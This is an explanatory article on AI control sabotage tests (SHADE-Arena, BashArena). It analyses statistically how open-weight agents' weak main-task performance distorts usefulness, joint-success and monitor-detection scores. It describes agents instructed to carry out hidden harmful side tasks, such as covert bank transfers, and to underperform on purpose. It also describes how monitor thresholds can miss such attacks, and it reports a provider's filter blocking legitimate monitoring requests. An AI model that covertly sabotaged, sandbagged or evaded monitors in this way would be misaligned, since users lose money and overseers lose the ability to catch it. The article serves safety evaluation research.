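# Weak main-task performance of open-weight models in agent sabotage tests

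## What these tests measure and why open-weight models are used in them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, open a bank page and make a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, presents the tools, keeps earlier steps in context and returns an error when a call fails. People already let such agents write code and operate computers for them. Researchers in AI control, a branch of safety research, deliberately assume that an agent may be working against its user and ask whether the safeguards around it would still hold.

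Researchers cannot wait for an agent to attempt sabotage on its own, so they instruct one to do it. They give a model some legitimate work, called the main task, and in some runs they also give it a secret harmful goal, called the side task. These tests measure ability rather than inclination. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced SHADE-Arena, one of the best-known collections of such tests, it said the aim was to learn whether models can carry out complex sabotage, and that other research would have to settle whether they would do so unprompted.

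Researchers often run sabotage tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, retrain and inspect. These models stand in for the frontier models that people worry about, which researchers cannot work with in the same way. The stand-ins often fail the main task, which is a problem because nearly every score in a sabotage test depends on that task in some way.

### One task, two kinds of run

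In one example from Anthropic's announcement, a user owes money to several friends. The agent's main task is to read the emails that mention the debts and send each friend the right amount from the user's bank account. Its side task is to send $5,000 to a particular person the user does not know.

In an honest run, the agent receives only the main task. In an attack run, it also receives a side task, which it tries to complete unnoticed while finishing the main task. In *Control OSWorld* (Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov, 2026), a set of tests for agents that use a mouse and keyboard, the two kinds of run differ only in the agent's instructions. The honest runs therefore serve as a control group, showing how well or badly the agent works when it has only the main task to do.

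A grader, usually a program but sometimes a second model, then checks the two tasks separately. The main-task pass rate is the share of runs in which the grader marks the legitimate work as done, and the attack success rate is the share in which the agent achieves the harmful goal. Suppose the agent pays two of three friends, forgets the third, and sends the $5,000, so it fails the main task but completes the side task. This run counts toward an attack success rate based only on the side task, but not toward joint success, which requires the agent to complete both tasks in the same run without being detected.

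The choice between those two scores makes a large difference. When Anthropic tested fourteen models on SHADE-Arena, none scored above 30% on joint success, but the strongest completed the side task undetected almost 60% of the time.

A monitor is a model or program that scores how suspicious a run looks, typically from 0 to 100. Anthropic set the threshold for detection at 80. Other researchers choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of honest runs or honest steps that the monitor flags, and set the threshold to produce that rate on honest runs. *BashArena*, by Kaufman, Lucassen and colleagues, allows the monitor to flag 4% of honest runs. *LinuxArena*, a newer and larger collection, allows it to flag 1% of steps. The two rates are not directly comparable, and the per-step limit may well be laxer. If false alarms occurred independently across steps, a monitor that flagged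 1% of steps would flag about 40% of honest runs that were 50 steps long.

A protocol is the whole set of safeguards around the agent, including the monitor. Safeguards can hinder honest work, so researchers also report usefulness, or how much legitimate work gets done under the protocol. Some convert this to a scale, here called rescaled usefulness, where zero is the score of a weaker, trusted model working alone and one is the score of the stronger agent with no safeguards. Researchers call a model "trusted" when they assume it is not scheming, usually because it is too weak to do so effectively. By the same convention, they call the stronger agent "untrusted" regardless of how it has behaved.

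### The environments

SHADE-Arena consists of office-style tasks involving things such as email, documents and bank accounts. Anthropic reports an average of about 25 steps per task, but this figure should be treated with a little caution because *Spilling the Beans* (2025), in which another team used the same tasks, gives a typical length of 35 to 150 turns. In the open-weight agent runs collected for *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), two large Chinese models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, averaged about 31 and 24 steps respectively. Those averages include honest and attack runs, both successful and failed, so they rise when an agent takes unnecessary steps and fall when it gives up early.

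Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues built BashBench, a set of 257 multi-step system administration tasks, for what they describe as the first control evaluation in an agent environment. Its successor, BashArena, is a separate dataset of 637 Linux administration and infrastructure tasks, so pass rates on the two are not directly comparable. Kaufman and colleagues score main tasks in BashArena by the average fraction of test cases that pass, which gives an agent credit for partly finished work that an all-or-nothing grader would count as a failure.

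ControlArena is a software library, not a dataset, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It packages environments of this sort with tools for running experiments in them. AISI explains in *Introducing ControlArena* that it created the library because every earlier study had to build its own infrastructure from scratch. BashArena comes as a ControlArena environment, and Control OSWorld also runs on the library.

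### Why researchers choose open-weight models

These environments do not require an open-weight agent. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, and the attacker in the main result of *BashArena* is Claude Sonnet 4.5. A closed model behind a paid API is often enough for a researcher who only wants to give an agent instructions and watch what it does, but open weights matter when the experiment needs more than that.

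The clearest reason to use open-weight models is that researchers can study their internal states. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it runs and tries to predict, for example, whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. The interfaces that companies sell do not expose those numbers, so outsiders cannot use probes on closed frontier models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists work on internal states first among the benefits of open weights for research, and Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their agents on open-weight models for this reason. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that followed the start of sabotage than a strong text-only monitor did.

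A paid interface also allows retraining only on the provider's terms, if at all. Safety researchers retrain models so that they know the right answer in advance. They teach a model a hidden goal, teach it to deny having one, and then check whether their detector notices. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight such models, seven of which already existed, and picked the underlying Qwen model partly because others had built these versions on it. A reason more relevant to sabotage tests comes from AISI's research agenda, which suggests training attackers by reinforcement learning because an attacker that only follows instructions is only as good as the instructions researchers thought of.

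Some companies used to sell a limited form of retraining, and at least one is ending the service. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning service could no longer start jobs on it. Existing customers will lose that ability on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

The same page lists shutdown dates for older model snapshots. Once a company shuts a snapshot down, outsiders can no longer rerun an experiment on it, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was. Open weights make only some of the work repeatable, though. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the training data and code. Most of SHADE-Arena is also private, to keep it out of future models' training data, so anyone trying to replicate an experiment has to ask Anthropic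 for the tasks, even if the model is freely available.

Another reason to use open-weight models is that closed models can refuse parts of the work. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to act as a monitor, which reads and rates an agent's steps. It scored 18,286 of 21,720 steps from Qwen3.5-397B. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the other 3,434, mostly under its policy on cyber content. The filter blocked about half of the sabotage steps but only about 5% of the rest. If a block counts as "not flagged", Opus 5.5 performs no better than chance, but that result is little evidence of how well it can read a transcript. Kimi K3, which the researchers could run themselves, refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps they gave it. The blocked requests were to judge sabotage rather than commit it, so they do not show that a closed model would be unusable as the agent. They do show that a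 provider's filter can remove much of the data on sabotage steps, where it matters most.

Cost is probably the weakest of the usual reasons for using open-weight models. Open weights let researchers with little money build on models that others have paid to train, but the experiments are still large, and running a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a lot of hardware. Hollinsworth and colleagues planned 3,140 BashArena runs per agent, and to save money they had their text-reading monitors, including Kimi K3, score only about every fourth step.

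A few outsiders avoid these obstacles. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk staff. Most researchers have no such arrangement and will keep using models they can download.

### Tasks that weak models are meant to fail

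*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at several months. Many models only that far behind still fail at a 25-step office job, partly because the people who design these environments choose tasks that weaker models cannot do.

AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* says a good environment should have main tasks such that "frontier models are reasonably competent at them, but weaker models do much worse". AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* repeats the requirement almost word for word, and both say the aim is to rule out protocols that just use the trusted model. If the weak, trusted model could do the main tasks as reliably as the strong one, the sensible policy would be to use only the weak model. Nobody would then need a protocol, so the environment could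 not be used to tell a good one from a bad one.

Kaufman and colleagues cite the same property when they argue that BashArena is fit for purpose because newer models, and models that use more computing power, score higher on its main tasks. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov add that some spare capability is desirable because doing something covertly usually takes more capability than doing the task alone. They chose their main tasks from a benchmark on which frontier models score high but below the maximum.

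A weak open-weight model used as the strong agent does badly because the designers chose tasks that models like it would do badly on. Its scores may be so close to zero that real differences don't show up (a floor effect). The trusted model may also do the tasks about as well as the agent it is supposed to be weaker than, which AISI's requirement is meant to prevent. These results don't mean that the environment is broken or that open weights in themselves make a model worse at the tasks.

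Open-weight models are weaker relative to the frontier models of the day, but they are improving, so it matters a good deal which one a study used. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, in honest SHADE-Arena runs, the larger Qwen3.5 models passed between 4.5% and 15.2% of main tasks, while Kimi K3 passed 42.5%.

### The claim under examination

Researchers who test safeguards on a weak model usually hope to learn something about a capable frontier agent. That inference depends on four claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true.

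If a protocol only slightly reduces how much legitimate work an open-weight stand-in completes, it should have a similarly small effect on a frontier agent. But if the stand-in completes almost no work even without the protocol, the measured drop will be small however disruptive the protocol is.

Weak main-task performance could either reduce or increase an agent's opportunity for sabotage. Under AISI's agenda, side tasks should need no tools or permissions beyond those of the main task, so an agent that fails early in the main task may never reach the side task. But an agent that skips the main task altogether has all its steps left for the side task. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov evaluate their monitors only on attack runs in which the agent completed the side task, so that they don't credit a monitor for an agent's failed sabotage.

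How easily sabotage can be detected depends on what honest runs look like, and a struggling agent's honest runs are full of mistakes. In AISI's *Why we're working on white box control*, researchers told two open Llama models to underperform on purpose and tried to detect this from the models' internal states. Detection worked very well for the smaller model on simple tasks. It worked less well for the larger model on a multi-stage coding task, partly because the detector could not separate deliberate failure from the greater number of honest errors. Accuracy also dropped when the larger model did simple tasks, so honest errors do not fully explain the decline. Underperforming on purpose differs from pursuing a side task, but honest errors may make side tasks harder to detect too.

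The last claim requires less than the others, because it could hold even if every number from a weak agent were wrong for a strong one. The protocol that did best against the weak agent might still do best against the strong one, which would be enough for a developer choosing between safeguards. But the ranking might not carry over, since two protocols can look equally good against a clumsy agent and differ only against a skilled one.

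## What main-task failure does to each score: the arithmetic

A low main-task pass rate affects the scores in a sabotage test in different ways. It magnifies small losses of usefulness, limits how high joint success can be, changes which tasks a conditional harm rate describes, and can make detection look either easier or harder. The examples below use invented agents, protocols and numbers because one quantity rarely changes alone in real experiments.

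### Rescaled usefulness

Let T be the share of main tasks that the trusted model passes on its own, U the share that the untrusted agent passes with no safeguards, and S the share that the agent passes under the protocol. Rescaled usefulness is

(S − T) / (U − T).

The denominator is the extra work that the stronger agent does compared with the trusted model, and the numerator is the part of that extra work that remains under the protocol. If the protocol lowers performance by L, so that S = U − L, the score equals 1 − L/(U − T). The same loss therefore lowers the score more when the agent is only slightly better than the trusted model.

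Suppose T is 0.10 and the protocol lowers an agent's U by two percentage points. An agent that starts at U = 0.60 falls to 0.58, for a rescaled score of 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. An agent that starts at 0.15 falls to 0.13, for a rescaled score of 0.03/0.05, or 0.60. The rescaled scores alone would make the protocol look nearly harmless with the first agent and very disruptive with the second, although both lost the same two points.

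Whether a protocol would lower both agents' pass rates by the same amount depends on how it works. Suppose it sends a random share d of the tasks to the trusted model and lets the agent do the rest without intervention. The pass rate is then (1 − d)U + dT, and rescaled usefulness is exactly 1 − d for any U above T. Rescaling therefore suits this kind of protocol, and testing with a weak agent gives the right answer, though a noisy one.

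Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 4% of honest runs (the rate BashArena allows) and every stopped run counts as a failure. If the false alarms fall evenly on passing and failing runs, each agent loses 4% of its passes. Rescaled usefulness is then 0.95 for the agent that starts at 0.60 and 0.88 for the one that starts at 0.15. The distortion is smaller than with the fixed two-point loss, but in the same direction.

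The plain drop in the pass rate has no small denominator, but it understates the harm to a weak agent's work. A protocol that halves an agent's completed work lowers the pass rate by 30 percentage points from 0.60 but by only 7.5 points from 0.15, so it looks four times less harmful with the weak agent. On the rescaled measure, the same protocol scores 0.40 with the strong agent and −0.50 with the weak one. Neither measure is reliable alone, and a reader who has S, T and U can calculate both.

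If U equals T, the fraction is undefined. If U is below T, the denominator is negative. For example, if an agent passes 8% of tasks without safeguards and 6% with them, and the trusted model passes 10%, the agent's rescaled usefulness is (−0.04)/(−0.02), or 2. That is twice the supposed maximum, even though the protocol cut the agent's pass rate by a quarter.

Researchers who study whether a weak model's labels can train a stronger model use a measure of the same form, called "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it as the score of the student (the stronger model trained on those labels) minus the weak model's score, divided by the strong model's best score minus the weak model's score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid when the weak model scores higher than the strong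 model's best. The same rule would make sense for rescaled usefulness.

### How noise enters the ratio

Real pass rates are estimates from a limited number of runs, unlike the exact rates used so far. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate p from n independent runs as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. It gives the standard error of the difference between two rates as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

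With 375 runs each for U and T, the standard error of the gap between 0.15 and 0.10 is 2.4 points, or 48% of the gap. For the gap between 0.60 and 0.10, it is 3.0 points, or 6% of the gap. The absolute errors are nearly the same, so the larger relative error in the first case comes almost entirely from dividing by a smaller gap.

The ratio has the same problem. If S also comes from 375 runs, the usual 95% interval for a ratio of two noisy quantities is 0.83 to 1.11 for the strong agent's 0.96, and about −0.85 to 5.1 for the weak agent's 0.60. With the weak agent, the researcher would therefore learn almost nothing about this protocol even from 375 runs per condition, which is a fairly large experiment.

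These figures assume that all the runs are independent. They may not be, for two reasons, one of which reduces the error. If both models attempt the same tasks and tend to do worse on the same ones, comparing them task by task cancels out some of the luck in the choice of tasks. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the error in the weak agent's gap falls from 48% to 34%, which is still large.

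The other reason makes the estimates less precise. Researchers often repeat a small number of tasks many times. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, got their 700 SHADE-Arena runs from 14 scenarios. Fifty runs of one scenario give less information about office work in general than one run of each of fifty scenarios. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks. If the 375 runs were 25 attempts at each of 15 tasks and ρ were 0.3, the multiplier would be 8.2, and the runs would carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. The standard error of U alone would then be 5.3 points, more than the gap between the weak agent and the trusted model.

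Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters on real benchmarks by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 maths problems from either 100 different templates or only ten. The standard deviation of a small model's score across draws was 2.65 points with 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

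The correction can also be small. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.04 for coding tasks grouped by software repository, compared with 0.74 for the maths templates. Neither estimate applies directly to repeated runs of one agent task, so anyone planning such a test would have to estimate ρ from earlier results. The correction matters only for claims about tasks in general. For a claim about how a protocol affects just these 15 tasks, differences between tasks are not a source of error.

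Adding runs per task therefore stops helping fairly soon. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from zero to certain, repeated runs can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding new tasks reduces it.

### Scores near zero

A very weak agent's pass rate p has a small standard error, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches zero. The differences between protocols shrink faster than the error does, so they become harder to detect.

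Suppose again that a protocol halves the work an agent completes, and that a researcher has 375 runs with the protocol and 375 without. If a stronger agent's pass rate falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the difference is almost nine times its standard error and easily detectable. If a weaker agent's pass rate falls from 0.04 to 0.02, the difference is only 1.6 times its standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. Because of this floor effect, the researcher would need about 1,140 runs per condition with the weaker agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the halving, compared with about 40 with the stronger one.

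When an agent's pass rate is exactly zero, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes such intervals as "incorrectly suggesting certainty" and shows the problem on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that gives sensible results near zero. For an agent that fails all of 50 runs, the Wilson interval is 0 to about 7%, so the agent could be unable to do the task at all or could succeed as often as one time in fifteen.

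More runs will not always separate two agents at the floor. If both get stuck at the same step of every task, both have a true pass rate of zero, however much better one of them is at everything before or after that step. Partial credit can help, if the grader gives it for the steps on which the agents differ. BashArena's average share of passed test cases is one example. (The formula with p(1 − p) does not apply to fractional scores like these. Miller notes that it tends to make the error bars too wide, and he uses the observed spread of the scores instead.)

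### Joint success

Take a set of attack runs. Let p be the share in which the agent passes the main task, and q the share in which it completes the side task without detection. Joint success requires both, so it cannot be larger than either p or q. It also cannot be smaller than p + q − 1. To see why, count the runs that miss out: a share 1 − p fails the main task and a share 1 − q fails on the side task, so even if no run fails both, at least 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q) of the runs must succeed at both. Joint success therefore lies between

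max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

Suppose two agents both complete the side task undetected in 55% of runs. One passes the main task 85% of the time, so its joint success rate must be between 40% and 55%. The other passes 12% of the time, so its rate must be between 0% and 12%. Joint success makes the weaker agent look far less dangerous, even though it does the same amount of undetected harm.

A low main-task pass rate also makes it hard to infer the undetected side-task rate from the joint success rate. Suppose a reader knows only that joint success was 5%. If the main-task pass rate was 85%, the undetected side-task rate was between 5% and 20%, which is a useful range. If the main-task pass rate was 12%, the undetected side-task rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 93%, because the agent may also have completed the side task undetected in any number of the 88% of runs where it failed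 the main task.

Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results show a similar pattern. The strongest model completed the side task undetected in almost 60% of runs, and its joint success rate was at most 30%. If both figures come from the same runs, the model completed the side task undetected but failed the main task in nearly 30% of them or more.

How the two tasks interact determines where joint success falls between the bounds. If success at one task were independent of success at the other, the joint rate would be p times q, or 47% for the stronger agent and 7% for the weaker. The rate would be higher if some scenarios were easier to navigate than others, because the agent would tend to succeed or fail at both tasks together. It would be lower under a tight step limit, because steps spent on the side task would leave fewer for the main one.

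The bounds need no assumption about any of that, but they do require p and q to come from the same runs. The pass rate from honest runs can't replace p, because a secret second task may change how well the agent does the first one. A pass must also mean the same thing in both scores. If a grader reports the average share of test cases passed, an average of 0.40 might come from an agent that passes exactly half the tests in 80% of its runs. If passing half the tests counts as success, joint success could then be as high as 80%.

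Joint success is still a reasonable measure in some cases. If a user would inspect any unfinished job, they would probably discover sabotage that accompanied a failed main task, so it is reasonable not to count it. But some harms, such as a bank transfer, may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone looks. For such harms the side-task rate matters more, and a weak agent's low joint score doesn't show that its side-task rate is low.

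### Counting only the runs that pass

A researcher who distrusts a weak agent's failures might analyze only the runs in which it passed the main task, as some safety benchmarks do. The agent behaved most like a competent one in those runs, but most of them are on easy tasks.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent does harm on 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. If it passes the main task in all of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, its harm rate among passing runs is 60%. A stronger agent has the same harm rates on each kind of task, but passes all of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. If passing and harm are unrelated within each kind of task, its harm rate among passing runs is 41%, which is 19 points lower even though it is just as harmful on both kinds of task.

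*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) gives an exact formula for this error. The conditional rate minus the overall rate equals the covariance of harm and passing, divided by the pass rate. The paper derives the formula for a different outcome, but the algebra holds for any two yes-or-no results. In the example, the covariance is 0.10 and the weak agent's pass rate is 0.50, which gives the 20-point gap. The gap disappears if harm and passing are uncorrelated, or if the agent passes everything. A low pass rate allows a very large gap but does not create one on its own. With an overall harm rate of 40%, the rate among passing runs could be anything from 0 to 100% if the pass rate is 5%, but only between 37% and 42% if the pass rate is 95%.

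The error can go in either direction. If the side task is simple and the agent turns to it when it can't do the main task, harm will be more common on hard tasks. Swapping the two harm rates in the example makes the weak agent's conditional rate 20%, half its true overall rate.

Pan and Pan also measured the gap on real models, though not for sabotage. They changed a value partway through an arithmetic problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. They then compared how often it did across all problems with how often it did on the problems the model had originally solved. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 51.5% of the original problems correctly. It responded correctly to the change on 50.7% of all problems and 58.1% of the solved ones, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models that had missed some of the original problems had gaps in the same direction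 of 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Pan and Pan adjusted for difficulty by reweighting GLM-5.3's solved problems by the number of operations in each, but this removed only 23 to 34% of the gap. Solved problems differed from unsolved ones in ways that the operation count did not capture. Pan and Pan advise scoring every case whenever the outcome can be measured in all of them. Sabotage tests usually meet that condition, because the grader checks the side task separately.

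### Comparing protocols among successful runs

Counting only passing runs distorts the harm rate more when the intervention being tested also affects which runs pass. With the same easy and hard tasks, suppose an agent passes all of them without safeguards but only the easy ones under a protocol, and the protocol has no effect on harm. Among passing runs, the harm rate is 40% without the protocol and 60% with it, so the protocol appears to make the agent more dangerous.

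Statisticians know this problem from medical trials in which some patients die before the doctors can measure the outcome. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, works through an invented trial of a drug meant to improve quality of life:

| Share of patients | Who survives | Quality of life with drug | Quality of life without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
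| 20% | Survive either way | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Survive only with the drug | 600 | undefined |
| 20% | Survive only without the drug | undefined | 800 |
| 20% | Die either way | undefined | undefined |

Survivors who took the drug have an average quality of life of 700, since a third of them come from the group at 900 and two thirds from the group at 600. Survivors who did not take it average 750. The drug raises quality of life by 200 points among the only patients for whom both numbers exist. Comparing the two averages seems to show a 50-point drop because they cover different groups of people.

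Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed sorting patients by what would happen to them under both treatments, as the table does, and comparing treatments only within a row, or "principal stratum". Because a patient's row does not depend on the treatment the patient actually gets, a comparison within a row is a causal effect. For agents, the rows would be the tasks that an agent passes both with and without the protocol, only without it, only with it, or never. In the example of the useless protocol, the easy tasks are the first row. Their harm rate is 60% with and without the protocol, so the effect is correctly zero.

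Nobody can see which row a patient belongs to. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomised trial reveals how many people survive under each treatment but not how many would survive under both. Researchers can still put bounds on the effect. In Rubin's example, the bounds without further assumptions are −200 and +200, and the true effect equals one of them. Researchers often also assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise live. This narrows the range to between −150 and 0, which excludes the true effect because the assumption is false in this case. The equivalent assumption for agents is that a protocol never helps an agent pass a task it would otherwise fail. This seems plausible but could be false for a protocol in which a trusted model rewrites some of the agent's steps.

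Rubin's preferred solution is to measure something beforehand that predicts the row. Agent researchers have an advantage over doctors here because they can run the same task repeatedly with and without the protocol, but the advantage is limited, since an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a protocol does nothing and every task has a 50% pass rate. With one run each way, about a quarter of the tasks will pass without the protocol and fail with it, which could be mistaken for harm caused by the protocol. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, shows that three runs each way do not fix this. About 34% of tasks would still show fewer passes in the second condition by chance, and adding more tasks would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

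Another example from Zhang shows that matching tasks does not solve the problem by itself. An agent succeeds on half its runs whether or not it has access to an extra tool, and when it has access, it happens to use the tool in exactly the runs that succeed. If a researcher compares those runs with independent runs of the same tasks without the tool, the tool seems to raise success from 50% to 100%. It actually has no effect, and the difference appears because the researcher selected only runs that succeeded. A researcher who wants to compare harm on tasks the agent can do should therefore choose the tasks using a separate batch of runs, then count every run on those tasks, including those that fail.

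Some researchers doubt that principal strata are worth the effort. Pearl (2011) asks in the subtitle of *Principal Stratification* whether they are a goal or a tool. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the stratum of interest is an unknown group which may be tiny or empty, and that identifying the effect requires assumptions no experiment could refute. Size is a serious concern for weak agents. If an agent passes 5% of its tasks, the tasks it would pass both with and without a protocol make up at most 5% of the environment, and they are probably the least interesting ones.

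Scoring every run avoids these problems when measuring harm itself. The method is more relevant to outcomes that are undefined in some runs, as quality of life is for a dead patient. For example, how suspicious a completed sabotage looks is undefined when the agent never completes one. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov had good reason to test their monitors only on attack runs where the agent completed the side task. Two monitors can be compared fairly if they read the same completed runs. But completed runs from two different agents may involve different side tasks, so a difference in detection may have nothing to do with how well either agent hides its sabotage.

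### Detection

Weak main-task performance affects detection through the honest runs as well as the attack runs. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for honest runs and 2 for attack runs. To flag 1% of honest runs, the researcher sets the threshold at 2.33, and about 37% of attack runs score above that.

An agent that is worse at its main task may behave erratically in honest runs, with odd detours and unexplained retries. If this raises the standard deviation of the honest scores to 1.5, the threshold has to rise to 3.49 to keep false positives at 1%, and detection falls to 7%. If the honest runs stay the same but the attacks become clumsy, so that their scores average 3 instead of 2, detection rises to 75%. If both changes happen, detection is 31%.

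| Invented agent | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 4% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady honest runs, careful attacks | 37% | 60% | 0.92 |
| Erratic honest runs, careful attacks | 7% | 27% | 0.87 |
| Steady honest runs, clumsy attacks | 75% | 89% | 0.98 |
| Erratic honest runs, clumsy attacks | 31% | 65% | 0.95 |

The last column gives AUROC, a common measure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random attack run gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Detection is worse for the erratic, clumsy agent than for the steady, careful one at a 1% false-positive rate, but better at 4%, and AUROC is also higher. The two agents are equally easy to detect at a false-positive rate of about 2.3%. With the same monitor and the same runs, one researcher could therefore report that weak agents are easier to catch and another that they are harder,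 without either making an arithmetic error.

The strict threshold is so sensitive because it depends only on the most suspicious 1% of honest runs. Anything that produces a few strange-looking honest runs will raise it, even if the rest look ordinary. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem on BashArena. They ask an agent a question about its own conduct, then use probes to score its internal states. On BashArena's long runs, they had to ask a more specific question than on SHADE-Arena to avoid false positives.

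The exact percentages depend on the assumption of normal distributions, which is least reliable in the tails, where the threshold sits. They also depend on what else changes. If the attack runs of the erratic, clumsy agent also spread out to a standard deviation of 1.5, detection returns to exactly 37%, because its scores are then those of the steady, careful agent stretched by a factor of 1.5. Detection also stays at 37% if an agent with steady runs makes both its honest work and its attacks look one point more suspicious, because only the distance between the two averages matters.

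A threshold set on one agent can also be badly wrong for another. A threshold of 3.49, set for the erratic agent, would catch only 7% of the steadier agent's careful attacks and flag about one in 4,000 of its honest runs. A threshold of 2.33, set for the steadier agent, would flag 6% of the erratic agent's honest runs instead of 1%. A monitor tuned on an open-weight stand-in would need a new threshold before anyone used it on a frontier agent, even if it could tell sabotage from honest work equally well on both.

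Even for a single agent, the threshold is a rough estimate because only a few runs determine it. With 375 honest runs, a 1% threshold sits at about the fourth-highest score. Its true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, which corresponds to a detection rate of 22% to 50% for the steady, careful agent.

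## Task success of open-weight models in SHADE-Arena and BashArena

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested on SHADE-Arena had an overall success rate below 10%, and that failing to finish parts of the main task was one of the common reasons. To succeed overall, a model had to complete both the main task and the sabotage without being caught, so a low rate doesn't show which of these requirements it failed.

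Hollinsworth and colleagues graded the two tasks separately for six open-weight models: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They collected the runs to test their probes, so the pass rates are a by-product. They also ran three of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models on the same scenarios but have no task outcomes for them.

### Pass rates in SHADE-Arena

Each model attempted each scenario 25 times with the main task alone and 25 times with a side task added. The models reasoned before acting and used their developers' recommended sampling settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the models without a monitor and graded all the attempts afterwards. They used the checks supplied with the scenarios, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge wherever a check needed one.

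They changed the original benchmark in two ways that affect these rates. They removed its limit on total tokens, so an agent could keep working until it filled its context window. They also removed the reminders, given to an attacking agent at every turn, to carry out the side task. Neither change should make the main task harder, but the second probably lowered the side-task rates a little.

| Model | Side task, attack runs | Main task, honest runs | Main task, attack runs |
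|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.6% (4.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.0% (59.0%) | 4.5% (6.8%) | 2.4% (3.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.4% (66.5%) | 12.0% (15.3%) | 9.5% (12.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 68.5% (72.4%) | 10.4% (13.6%) | 6.1% (8.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.3% (76.8%) | 15.2% (20.0%) | 9.9% (14.0%) |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0% (71.9%) | 42.5% (56.2%) | 24.5% (33.6%) |

The first figure in each cell covers 15 scenarios, or about 375 runs. The figure in brackets covers the 10 of those scenarios on which Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their detectors.

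The number in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Once a model had 27 billion, size made little difference to its success at the legitimate work. The honest pass rates of the 27B and 397B models differ by 3.2 percentage points, and if the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.5 points. The data therefore don't show that a model almost fifteen times larger is any better at these office jobs. The larger model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time, so this ratio somewhat overstates its size advantage. The two models' side-task rates differ by 9.9 points, about three times the standard error. The main tasks are therefore too hard to separate the models, which is a mild floor effect.

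The same figures show which pairs of models could be used to measure rescaled usefulness. With Qwen3.5-397B as the untrusted agent and Qwen3.5-27B as the trusted model, the denominator would be those 3.2 points, with a standard error of 78% of its value. With Kimi K3 as the agent and Qwen3.5-397B as the trusted model, the denominator would be 27.3 points, with a standard error of 12%. Both experiments would use open-weight agents in the same environment, but only the second could measure how much a protocol reduces usefulness.

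Pass rates depend about as much on the choice of scenarios as on the choice of model. Kimi K3 passes 56% of the time on the ten scenarios used in the detector tests and about 15% on the other five, while Qwen3.5-397B passes 20% and about 6%. The rates for the other five come from subtracting the ten-scenario results from the 15-scenario results. Hollinsworth and colleagues left these five out of their detector tests because it was hard to tell which steps belonged to the side task. The detector results therefore come from noticeably easier scenarios, although the scenarios weren't selected for difficulty.

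This split also makes Kimi K3's 42.5% a less precise estimate for office work in general than it would normally be from 375 runs. The difference between the two groups of scenarios accounts for about 15% of the variation between its runs. That alone raises the standard error from 2.6 to roughly 5.5 points, and differences within each group would raise it further. The comparison between Kimi K3 and the Qwen models is more reliable because they all attempted the same scenarios.

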